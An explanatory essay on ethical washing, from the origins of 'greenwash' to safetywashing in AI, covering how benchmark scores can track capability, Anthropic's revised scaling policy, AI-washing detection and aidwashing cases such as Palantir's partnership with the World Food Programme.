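# Calling out safety-washing and other ethical washing: how it is done, what it costs and whether it works

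## What is ethical washing, and what does it mean to call it out?

Ethical washing is the practice of presenting an organisation or product as more ethical than it is. Possible examples are an oil company advertising its butterfly reserve, a hotel asking guests to reuse towels to save the planet, and an AI developer describing ordinary product work as safety research. Calling it out means publicly accusing a named organisation of making a specific misleading ethical claim. Environmental campaigners have done this since the 1980s, and other critics have since applied their vocabulary to animal welfare, humanitarian aid and artificial intelligence.

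### From whitewash to safetywashing

The "-washing" words all come from whitewash, a cheap paint that gives a dirty wall a clean surface. Merriam-Webster's *Whitewash* entry dates the noun to about 1584 and the verb to 1591. People later used the word for covering up faults of any kind. Similar compounds appeared in the 1980s, according to *Greenwashing and pinkwashing* (2022), an article on Grammarphobia, a blog about the English language. Greenwashing is the best known of them.

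Most accounts credit the word "greenwash" to Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist, who told an interviewer in 2011 that it "just came to me". According to *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025), Westerveld was studying pigeons in Samoa when he stopped at a resort in Fiji to surf and found a card in his room headed "Save Our Planet". Under its instructions, guests left towels on the rack to reuse them or on the floor to have them replaced. The hotel was expanding at the time, close to sensitive island ecosystems according to *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide from the American environmental group NRDC. Washing fewer towels would also save the hotel money. Westerveld's 1986 essay was reportedly titled "It all comes out in the greenwash".

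This story is poorly documented. Grammarphobia searched book, newspaper and scholarly databases for the essay without finding it, and Merriam-Webster's *greenwash* entry includes a note that no online reference states where the essay appeared, if it appeared at all. The word was also used earlier, in an August 1983 editorial in a Colorado newspaper, The Louisville Times, which mocked a plan for a strip of open land between two growing towns as "political greenwash". Westerveld may well have come up with the word independently, since anyone who knew "whitewash" could have.

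Greenwashing now means making misleading claims about environmental performance. Pinkwashing first meant trading on the pink ribbon of breast cancer campaigns. About a decade later, it also came to mean trading on support for gay rights. Humanewashing means making misleading claims about the treatment of farm animals, typically on meat and dairy labels. Aidwashing means using partnerships with aid organisations to improve a firm's reputation and distract from its misconduct.

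Critics of technology companies added the term ethics washing, which means using principles, boards or ethical language for reputation without letting them constrain decisions. Gatti and colleagues list a close relative, machinewashing, in which the company also hopes to head off regulation. Safetywashing is ethical washing about AI safety, and it includes passing off work that mainly makes AI more capable as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of the tests that researchers use to measure safety progress, uses the word in that narrower sense. AI washing means misstating how far a product or business uses AI. It is a separate matter, because a firm can do it without making any ethical claim.

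### Scholl's butterflies

Much of the later discussion of safetywashing refers back to *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post opens with the example of Chevron, an oil company that owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of environmental stewardship. Scholl cautioned in a footnote that the spending comparison seemed to come from a book hostile to large corporations and could be misleading, though the numbers had passed a rough check and the preserve and advertisements certainly existed.

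Chevron's fact sheet *El Segundo Blue Butterfly* describes an endangered insect, less than an inch across, that once ranged over 36 square miles. Its remaining habitat is some dunes near Los Angeles airport and two acres inside Chevron's El Segundo refinery. If that is right, the refinery preserve matters a great deal to the butterfly, whether or not it also benefits the company.

Scholl then turned to AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The field was attracting more money and attention every year, and he expected this to reward people for portraying their projects as more alignment-friendly than they were. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface that lets one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed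 that the project would harm safety, but admitted that he had talked to nobody there, knew the plans only from the website and might be missing something.

Scholl wanted a name because "it's easier to avoid things that are easier to notice", and a good label makes a thing easier to notice. This reads as advice to well-meaning researchers as much as criticism of cynical firms. The label was probably not new. A commenter, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and found little. The commenter thought most of those conversations had happened on Twitter and perhaps Slack, where a search would easily miss them. *Safetywashing* gave later writers something to link to, and forum authors were still linking to it in March 2026.

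### Four different accusations

Scholars have not settled what counts as washing. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, reviewed the research, found no agreed definition and argued for a broad one: any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. This covers everything from slight exaggeration to fabrication. But an accusation this broad does little to help shoppers choose, because it can apply to nearly every product. In 2007 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined the green claims of 1,018 products in large North American stores and concluded that all but one made claims that were false or risked misleading buyers. It is more useful to ask exactly what the critic is alleging, and there are at least four possibilities.

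The simplest form of ethical washing is a false statement. In December 2023 Italy's competition authority announced fines against the influencer Chiara Ferragni and the baker Balocco over a branded Christmas cake that sold for about three times the price of the plain version. As Gatti and colleagues recount, the marketing promised buyers that the extra money would fund a children's cancer ward in Turin. In fact, Balocco had made a fixed donation that did not depend on sales. A critic who makes this kind of charge needs little more than the claim and the fact that contradicts it.

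A true statement can also mislead. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of a slogan claiming that driers protect the environment because they "save trees from being used for paper towels". That may be true, but the slogan leaves out the electricity the driers use. Economists call it selective disclosure when a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Readers can also mislead themselves through what psychologists call the halo effect. For example, someone who learns that a firm's products are organic may assume that it runs on renewable energy too. Advertising researchers therefore test whether people who saw an advertisement hold more false beliefs than a comparison group who did not. Few critics have that sort of evidence, so they usually argue from how a reasonable reader would understand the words.

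Another form of ethical washing is making a promise that the company's conduct contradicts. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between the structure a firm presents publicly and what happens inside it. A company can set up a sustainability department but give it too few staff and no influence, or announce a policy and carry on as before. If a pledge is not due for ten years, the company has not yet broken it, so critics can at most show that its present conduct makes the pledge hard to believe.

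Lastly, a critic may accept that the claim is true and the good deed real, but object that the firm is using something minor to distract from a larger harm. The *Greenwash Guide* divides greenwash into unsubstantiated claims, "a fib", and irrelevant ones, "a distraction". Chevron's butterflies are the second kind. This charge is the most open to dispute because it rests on a judgement about proportion. The company can reply that it never presented a butterfly as a full account of its environmental record, and the critic can't point to a false statement.

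### Washing in good faith

A firm can do any of these things without meaning to deceive. Scholl was sure that people who earnestly care had put up some of the towel signs, and he guessed that the signs' net effect on the environment was mildly positive. He added that hotels might care less about wasted water if water were cheaper. Lyon and Montgomery agree that greenwashing need not be deliberate and may not always be bad for society. Frances Bowen, a scholar they discuss, reserves the word for deliberate cases. Their broader usage fits the facts better, because an audience is equally misinformed whether the speaker was lying or merely hopeful. It also means that critics don't have to prove intent.

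The writer of the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation for "greenwash" saw a benefit in it. The citation, Grammarphobia reports, comes from a 1987 issue of an anti-nuclear campaign's journal. The writer complained about an organisation that was commissioning nuclear power stations, but said of its greenwash, "thank god for it, because they create some very good nature reserves".

Sincere people risk deceiving themselves with their own safety-washing. In a comment under Scholl's post, MathiasKB described quitting a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament because he wanted to do something that looked like contributing to AI safety, though he had only a strained idea of how it would help. He thought most of the people he spoke to in the field were making a similar mistake. Someone in that position makes the misleading claim and is also the person it persuades most.

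### Calling out the claim and criticising the harm

An early example of calling out is Orr's 1989 letter to the Los Angeles Times, *What About People?*, which objected to Chevron's plan for a research park in the hills near San Diego. The company would move two million cubic yards of soil, add 16,000 car trips a day, disturb the habitat of endangered birds and destroy acres of valuable coastal scrub. Orr cited Chevron's advertisements about tiny blue butterflies, eagles and fish, and challenged its slogan: "What happened to 'Do people really care--PEOPLE DO'?"

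The letter's complaint about soil, traffic and birds criticises a harm, and would stand even if Chevron had never bought airtime. Its lines about the slogan call out a claim. Chevron could have answered the objection about the slogan by dropping the slogan, but only a change of plan would answer the objection about the birds. Calling out a claim therefore demands less of a firm than criticising the harm does, but it is easier to argue. The firm has already said in public what standard it wants to be judged by, so the critic can skip the dispute over whether that standard is right.

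Gatti and colleagues treat greenwashing as the joint product of a misleading message and someone's accusation that it misleads, and their dictionary of washing terms defines each one as "the accusation of" some practice. This reflects how much depends on the observer. But a misleading claim that nobody has caught still misleads the people who read it, and an accusation can be mistaken. Separating the claim from the accusation lets us ask whether the accusation is true.

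### How exposure is supposed to work

The case for calling out ethical washing rests on a sequence of events, any of which can fail to happen. A critic finds a gap between what a firm claims and what it does, and an audience learns of it. That audience can penalize the firm, for instance by buying elsewhere, resigning or pressing for regulation. To escape the penalty, the firm corrects the claim, corrects its conduct or goes quiet.

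Finding the gap often takes evidence that only the firm holds. Gatti and colleagues describe how McDonald's in Britain presented its new paper straws in 2018 as part of its commitment to the environment. The public learned the following year, from an internal memo obtained by The Sun, that the straws were not recyclable, unlike the plastic ones they replaced. Claims about AI safety are even harder to check. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers do not agree on what a safe approach to advanced AI would be, so a critic can easily mistake a disagreement about method for deception. This makes tests for detecting safetywashing important. Critics are also scarce. Another commenter under Scholl's post, jimrandomh, doubted that the API company's argument would fool a smart person, but noted that few people have time to critique the strategies of second- and third-tier AI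 companies, so even an absurd claim may meet no backlash.

News of the gap between claim and conduct then has to reach the people it would affect, and a letter to the editor competes with a television campaign. Some of those who hear the news will already have discounted the company's claim. In the economic models that Lyon and Montgomery review, sophisticated and sceptical audiences are hard to deceive because they give little weight to unsupported boasts. Exposure could help trusting people most, but they may not be the ones who read criticism of companies.

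People who hear that a firm is greenwashing, and believe it, may still have no way to penalise the firm, or may harm something else instead. Hotel guests can at least choose not to return. *Consequences of "greenwashing"* (2015), a quasi-experimental study, tested whether guests who recognise an ulterior motive behind a hotel's green claims grow sceptical, and whether scepticism affects their intention to return and to reuse their linen. Mcmurray (2015) warned hotels in a university news summary, *Hotel 'greenwashing' dirties eco-friendly reputation*, that they could lose repeat custom. But a guest who protests by refusing to reuse a towel costs the hotel only a few pence and wastes water. The Polaris Institute gave Coca-Cola a "greenwashing award" over unverifiable claims about cutting its water use, but such an award hurts a company only if somebody acts on it. A Californian customer put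 more direct pressure on SC Johnson by bringing a class action. He claimed that the "Greenlist" logo on its window cleaner had misled him into thinking an independent body had certified the product, and the company settled for an undisclosed sum.

A firm harmed by criticism still chooses its own response, and the easiest one is seldom what the critic wanted. British authorities once made Shell withdraw an image of a smokestack with flowers sprouting from it. That corrected the claim but did not itself reduce emissions. A firm may also decide to say less about its real environmental work, which is known as greenhushing. And a firm that does change its conduct may change the wrong thing. Lyon and Montgomery describe the scholar Frank Wijen's argument that, in fields where cause and effect are hard to trace, outsiders who force companies to adopt particular practices can end up with faithful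 compliance and no progress on the problem. Their example is biofuels, which firms adopt to reduce global warming although it is unclear that biofuels help.

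## How can an outsider tell a misleading safety claim from an honest one?

An AI company's safety claim usually rests on a test score, a description of its priorities or a promise about what it will do later. Outsiders can partly check these by asking whether a "safety" score mostly measures how capable a model is, comparing the company's conduct with its words, and comparing its present promises with its old ones. Each check can miss a misleading claim or make an honest one look bad.

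### Safety scores that track capability

Developers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A new model may score higher than the last one on a safety benchmark because of safety work or because it is more capable in general. Ren and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much the scores on a given safety benchmark reflect general capability.

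They started with general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination:

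capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ᵦ*z*ᵢᵦ

Here *z*ᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on through all *b* benchmarks. For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores.

The last step is to correlate the capability scores with scores on a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is +1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

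ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models.

The following example uses invented scores for five models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. A higher score on the jailbreak test means the model resists jailbreaks better.

| Model (invented) | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
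|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2 | 75 | 50 |

The truthfulness test ranks the models in order of capability, except that B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test Σ*d*² is 20, which gives ρ = 0. A company could expect to improve its truthfulness score, but not its jailbreak score, just by training a more capable model.

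The real results, which the study gives as percentages, varied just as widely:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
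| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. This comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because a composite score is less noisy than a single benchmark and so tends to correlate better with other measures. Even so, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

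A benchmark like that allows safetywashing because a company can raise its score by spending more on training and then report the rise as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions contain enough information to settle the answer, and the test's designers included these as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

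A safety claim can be true even if the benchmark behind it correlates highly with general capability. Calibration, for example, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it is a poor way to show that one company's model is better calibrated than another's. But it may isolate an improvement in calibration well enough when researchers test a single model before and after applying a new technique. An outsider should therefore ask whether a company compared the same model with and without the safety technique, or an old model with a new one. Ren and colleagues doubted that a norm of holding the model constant would last, because researchers elsewhere in the field had already drifted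 away from measures that controlled for capability.

A low correlation proves even less, since a safety benchmark graded by coin toss would have a correlation with capability close to zero. The WMDP figure is strongly negative by design. Models score higher on that benchmark when they know less about dangerous subjects, so a model that knew nothing would do very well. The method can therefore show only that a score is weak evidence of safety work, not that it is good evidence.

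### Later tests of the tests

The models in that study date from 2024 and earlier, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest. The way researchers use benchmarks has changed too. Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, as a benchmark of alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models choose dangerous actions, used the same ranking, now called LMArena, to measure general capability. The ranking's correlation with safety was only about 0.10.

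Other work has made the correlations harder to interpret. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of 0.84 between general knowledge and cultural sensitivity, which fell to 0.23 after subtracting each model's average and each language's average. Companies that build strong models may also do more safety training, and a raw correlation can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability. But subtracting each model's average also removes most of the difference in capability between models.

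In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1+π), where π is the proportion of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

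The choice of metric also changed the answer to Ren's question. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge when Wang and colleagues counted accuracy on safe and unsafe records equally, but at only 0.16 when they counted accuracy on safe records alone. A small sample could also have led a critic to publish a false finding. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off between one part of R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks (ρ = −0.64), but it disappeared when they used 18 models (ρ = +0.02).

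The benchmarks also ranked the models' safety differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm but last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm gives credit for any harmful step an agent fails to complete, whether it refused or was incapable, so weakness may explain part of that first place. A developer could truthfully quote only the AgentHarm result, and a reader would need the other results to see that it was misleading.

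Another response has been to stop relying on any single number. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a Safety Washing Index, a checklist for auditors based on five ways evaluations can make a language model look safer than it is. It supports each of the five with other researchers' published results, and it also sets four formal requirements for designing evaluations. The paper uses "safety washing" to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate safety, which can happen without anyone making a dishonest claim. A bad result on the index would therefore be a reason to distrust a score, but not yet a reason to accuse the company that reported it of dishonesty.

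### Words and conduct

Many safety claims come with no score. When a company says it takes safety seriously, for example, an outsider can judge the claim only by the company's language and behaviour.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined how OpenAI's language changed between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, counted terms by year and read the relevant passages. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the peak year, these words appeared seven times, while "safe" or "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The article that used ethics-related words most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word "ethics".

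This is a careful record of what OpenAI talked about, but it is weak evidence of washing, because ethics washing depends on ethical language and OpenAI barely used any. The labels on its articles are more suggestive. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. An article can still deal with unfair treatment without using that word. The yearly counts are raw totals, so they rise when a company publishes more. Some words also have more than one meaning. "Policy" peaked in 2017, probably because in reinforcement learning it means the rule by which a program chooses its actions.

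An outsider can learn more from a company's conduct than from its vocabulary, especially when the company gives something up. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defended his company's record by pointing to such decisions. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control. A company that cared only about its image would have little reason to give up revenue. But Amodei chose the examples himself, and a company can have several motives for delaying a product.

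A critic can also compare a company's conduct with its stated beliefs. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argued that leaders of AI companies admit to a sizeable chance that their technology will destroy humanity, and excuse building it by saying that they can do so more safely than their rivals. He wrote that anyone who takes on that work must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary, and in his view Anthropic does not. The argument depends on a premise about what the belief obliges a company to do, and Anthropic could accept the danger but reject that premise. The comparison is much clearer when the company has said in advance what it will do.

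### Broken promises and revised ones

The best-known promise of this kind is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It is a safety framework, a document in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

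Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, kept existing safeguards but dropped the implied pause. It also moved some demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model, from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In their place, it introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not "hard commitments".

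Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

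Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quoted the company as citing "heightened competition". But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company.

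A company breaks a promise if it acts against it while the promise still stands, but revises it openly if it announces the change before acting, shows the old wording and explains why. By that standard, Anthropic's change in February 2026 was an open revision. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and in July it said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It also publishes each 3.x version with a marked-up copy showing the changes. People who relied on the original promise, for example by taking a job at the company, can still reasonably feel let down without having been deceived about the current policy.

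The critics have a better case that people were misled before the policy was revised. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote of the old policy. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second widened this to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment was therefore always conditional, but many people understood it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. If there was safetywashing, it was in how the company presented the policy before 2026, not in the revision that made its conditions plain.

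Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

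Openness is a limited test, because a company that can rewrite its policy whenever it likes will rarely need to break it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changed thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Outsiders can track these changes only because the old versions remain available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* likewise preserves the wording of individual goals. One, set in February 2026, was to find weaknesses in the company's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The updates record that Anthropic met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, which Williams and Freund call grading one's own homework.

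Other revisions leave hardly any trace. OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and later just as "Safety", and Wilfley and colleagues could confirm this only through a web archive. That change was trivial, but a company could alter a serious commitment in the same way, so it helps critics to save a copy of any promise they may want to cite. They also need the exact wording, because vague wording lets both sides claim to be right, as happened in the 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

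### What if nobody agrees on what safety is?

Accusations of safety-washing face an objection that accusations of greenwashing mostly escape. *Beware safety washing*, a forum post, gave the example of a company that talks about safety when it means that its AI is unbiased or inoffensive. A commenter objected that preventing harm now is plausibly part of learning to prevent it later, and that with no agreed approach to safety, the accusation could be used to attack anyone with different priorities. The commenter's example was a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and works on present harms instead. That researcher could be accused of safety-washing despite honestly trying to make AI safer.

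The post's author accepted much of this, and replied that people were using the word "safety" for several different things. Some people work on bias because it may teach them how to control more powerful systems, and others because bias matters in itself. A third group finds the larger problem too hard, does something easier and calls it safety. Only the third case looks like washing, and an outsider would have to know the person's reasons to recognise it. The commenter liked the idea of saying "existential safety" when people mean that, which would remove some of the confusion.

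Statistics alone can't settle whether a safety claim is misleading, because people disagree about what safety means. By Ren and colleagues' measure, most bias benchmarks do well, since their scores don't simply rise with capability, but that wouldn't impress someone who thinks safety means preventing human extinction. The measure also depends on a particular view of safety, because it counts only improvements that more capable models would not have brought anyway. If a model repeats fewer falsehoods because it is larger, the improvement is real but doesn't count. Ren and colleagues reply that effort is better spent on problems that scale won't fix, and that the same growth in capability makes models more useful for building weapons. They also observe that research often counts as safety work because of who wrote it, and that some of it would look like ordinary capabilities research if it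 had a new framing and a different author list. An outsider can imagine a paper with those changes without first agreeing on a definition of safety.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) treat disagreement about what safety means as a reason for more scrutiny. They analysed how the language in 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots distributes authority and blame. The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who would be accountable, and they presented internal committees and selective calls for regulation as governance. If safety has no agreed meaning, the most influential companies will define it, and De and colleagues warn researchers against adopting that definition uncritically. The paper's own definition is also contestable, as it includes equitable access and inclusion. This kind of close reading can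 show how a document frames safety, but not whether its claims are false.

The objection is sound against overall verdicts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that what you think of the company, which he often criticises, depends on which parts you care about and what you think would be enough. The objection is much weaker against a narrow charge, because whether a company ran the test it said it would run, or whether its advertised improvement came from using a bigger model, does not depend on anyone's theory of safety. A critic who thinks a company has the wrong priorities can say so without alleging deception.

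### Accusing the wrong company

A false accusation harms a company that may have been honest, and makes the next accusation easier to dismiss. The risk is greater when software makes the accusations. The closest working example of such software detects AI washing, where claims are easier to check because a company that really uses AI tends to hire specialists and file patents. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a system that compares what Chinese listed companies say about AI with such evidence. It achieved an F1 score of 0.882 after training on 88,412 quarterly records from 4,892 companies.

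The model's training labels were imperfect. A rule first picked out companies that talked about AI more than most of their industry but invested less than most, and experts then reviewed a sample. When Wen and Guo compared the finished labels with the Chinese regulator's enforcement records, 87.6% of the positive labels were correct. About one in eight positive labels had no confirmed violation behind them, and some of those companies may have been innocent while others may have been guilty but escaped notice.

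When misconduct is rare, a large share of even a good detector's accusations are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 91% of the companies that are washing and wrongly flags 5% of those that aren't. Among 1,000 companies of which 100 are washing, it flags 91 guilty ones and 45 innocent ones, so a third of the accusations are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 are washing, the same detector flags 18 guilty companies and 49 innocent ones, so nearly three-quarters of the accusations are false.

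This matters less if a person examines each case and lets the company explain before anyone publishes its name. In Wen and Guo's test, 14 regulatory analysts who used the system cut their review time by 43% and caught more true cases. A detector for safetywashing would be harder to build because it would need many confirmed cases for training, and people who disagree about what safety requires would also disagree about which cases to include.

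## What do misleading humanitarian claims look like?

A company that donates its technology to an aid agency can benefit from the agency's reputation, because people assume that the agency would not work with a firm it distrusted. Using such partnerships to distract from misconduct is called aidwashing. It does not require a false statement, and the help may be entirely real. It is usually closer to Chevron's advertisements about protecting butterflies, which used real conservation work to draw attention away from the company's environmental harm.

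This makes the charge easy to make but hard to prove. Most companies that provide aid get some credit for it, and there is nothing wrong with that. A fair critic should show that the firm did something wrong elsewhere, that it used the aid work to look better, and that the resulting impression was misleading, perhaps because the firm exaggerated its help. Evidence of motive would strengthen the case, but outsiders rarely have any.

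### Free software for the World Food Programme

In 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, announced a five-year partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company whose main customers are intelligence, police and immigration authorities. Palantir donated software and services reportedly worth $45 million, which WFP used to bring its information on rations, transport and food costs into one system. Civil society groups objected that some of Palantir's other customers had values opposed to humanitarian work.

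The scholar who introduced the term aidwashing in 2023 asked why Palantir would pay for this when WFP had said the company could not see data about aid recipients or use WFP's data commercially. The scholar concluded that Palantir's main motive was to launder its reputation, and pointed out that the company had publicly celebrated WFP's 2020 Nobel Peace Prize shortly after listing on the stock market.

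This argument works by elimination, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. The scholar's article mentions that Palantir might have wanted experience it could sell to other aid agencies, or a way to recruit analysts who would otherwise avoid a company known for police and intelligence work. The scholar counts the recruitment motive as aidwashing too, but a company can also recruit people by describing its work truthfully. Almost any firm would also congratulate a partner on a Nobel Prize.

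WFP replied that the partnership was solely about efficiency and that it kept full control of the data. That answers an objection about privacy, but not one about reputation, which would apply even if Palantir never saw any names. The critic's case is also incomplete, because the article includes no estimate of how much food or money the software saved, so readers can't judge whether the good deed was small compared with the publicity.

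The article's other example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. It had faced fines and legal challenges in several countries for collecting people's photographs from the web without consent. In March 2022, Reuters revealed that Clearview was giving Ukraine free use of its search engine, partly to vet people at checkpoints. By April, Clearview had created more than 200 accounts at five government agencies. Officials also used the search engine to identify dead Russian soldiers, so that their families could be told and the bodies returned.

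Clearview's past misconduct is much better documented than Palantir's motive, but its partner was a government at war, not an aid organisation. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, calls this an unsuccessful attempt at aidwashing because no aid group took an active part. Critics disagreed about what Clearview wanted, though they were guessing from outside the company. A campaigner at Fight for the Future thought it was trying to normalise its product. The aidwashing scholar thought publicity more likely, since police forces around the world already used it.

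Opponents of such partnerships have had mixed success. In August 2022 UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, ended a three-month-old partnership with the investment company BlackRock after women's rights activists accused the firm of using it to clean up its image. According to Jefford (2025) in the Geneva newsletter *Daily Brief*, Save the Children suspended its work with Boston Consulting Group in July 2025 after reports that the firm had worked on plans to relocate people from Gaza. Protests did not end WFP's partnership with Palantir, and the aidwashing scholar suggests that campaigners struggled to explain what was wrong with a supply-chain project.

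### Chatbots for refugees

A humanitarian claim can also mislead by exaggerating the help. *Nonhuman humanitarianism* (Madianou, 2021) examined the claims that aid agencies and companies made about chatbots. It drew on 45 interviews between 2016 and 2020 with aid workers, donors, developers and others, and on visits to 12 industry events and hackathons. Madianou also tried the publicly available bots. None of the seven interviewee groups was made up of refugees, although she had earlier studied people affected by a typhoon in the Philippines.

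WFP had tested one of the bots in two refugee camps in Kenya. Its website promised "more natural conversations" in which people could ask their own questions. Madianou tried it ten times in 2020. It could tell her how much a single person in one camp would receive, but when she asked why the two camps got different amounts, it replied that it didn't understand and returned to the start. On 2 December it gave 27 May as the date of the next monthly payment. One of Madianou's interviewees warned that refugees could spend hours and money travelling to the wrong place because of a chatbot's mistake.

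These were mostly scripted programs, so the finding that they weren't intelligent is now dated. A current language model could handle Madianou's question, but it could give the wrong date just as easily if nobody updated its information. Other problems had little to do with intelligence. Fewer than 20% of households in one camp had a phone, and the bot worked only in English. WFP's team replied that most of the bot's intended users spoke English.

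Karim, a psychotherapy chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2016, is the clearest case of a project getting more publicity than the help it gave would justify. X2AI reportedly tried it on 60 people, in a country with over a million Syrian refugees, and The Guardian and The New Yorker ran feature articles about it. In the United States, the company offered a fuller version as a supplement to human therapists, but Madianou found no similar provision of therapists in Lebanon. One of her interviewees described such projects as "essentially advertising for companies".

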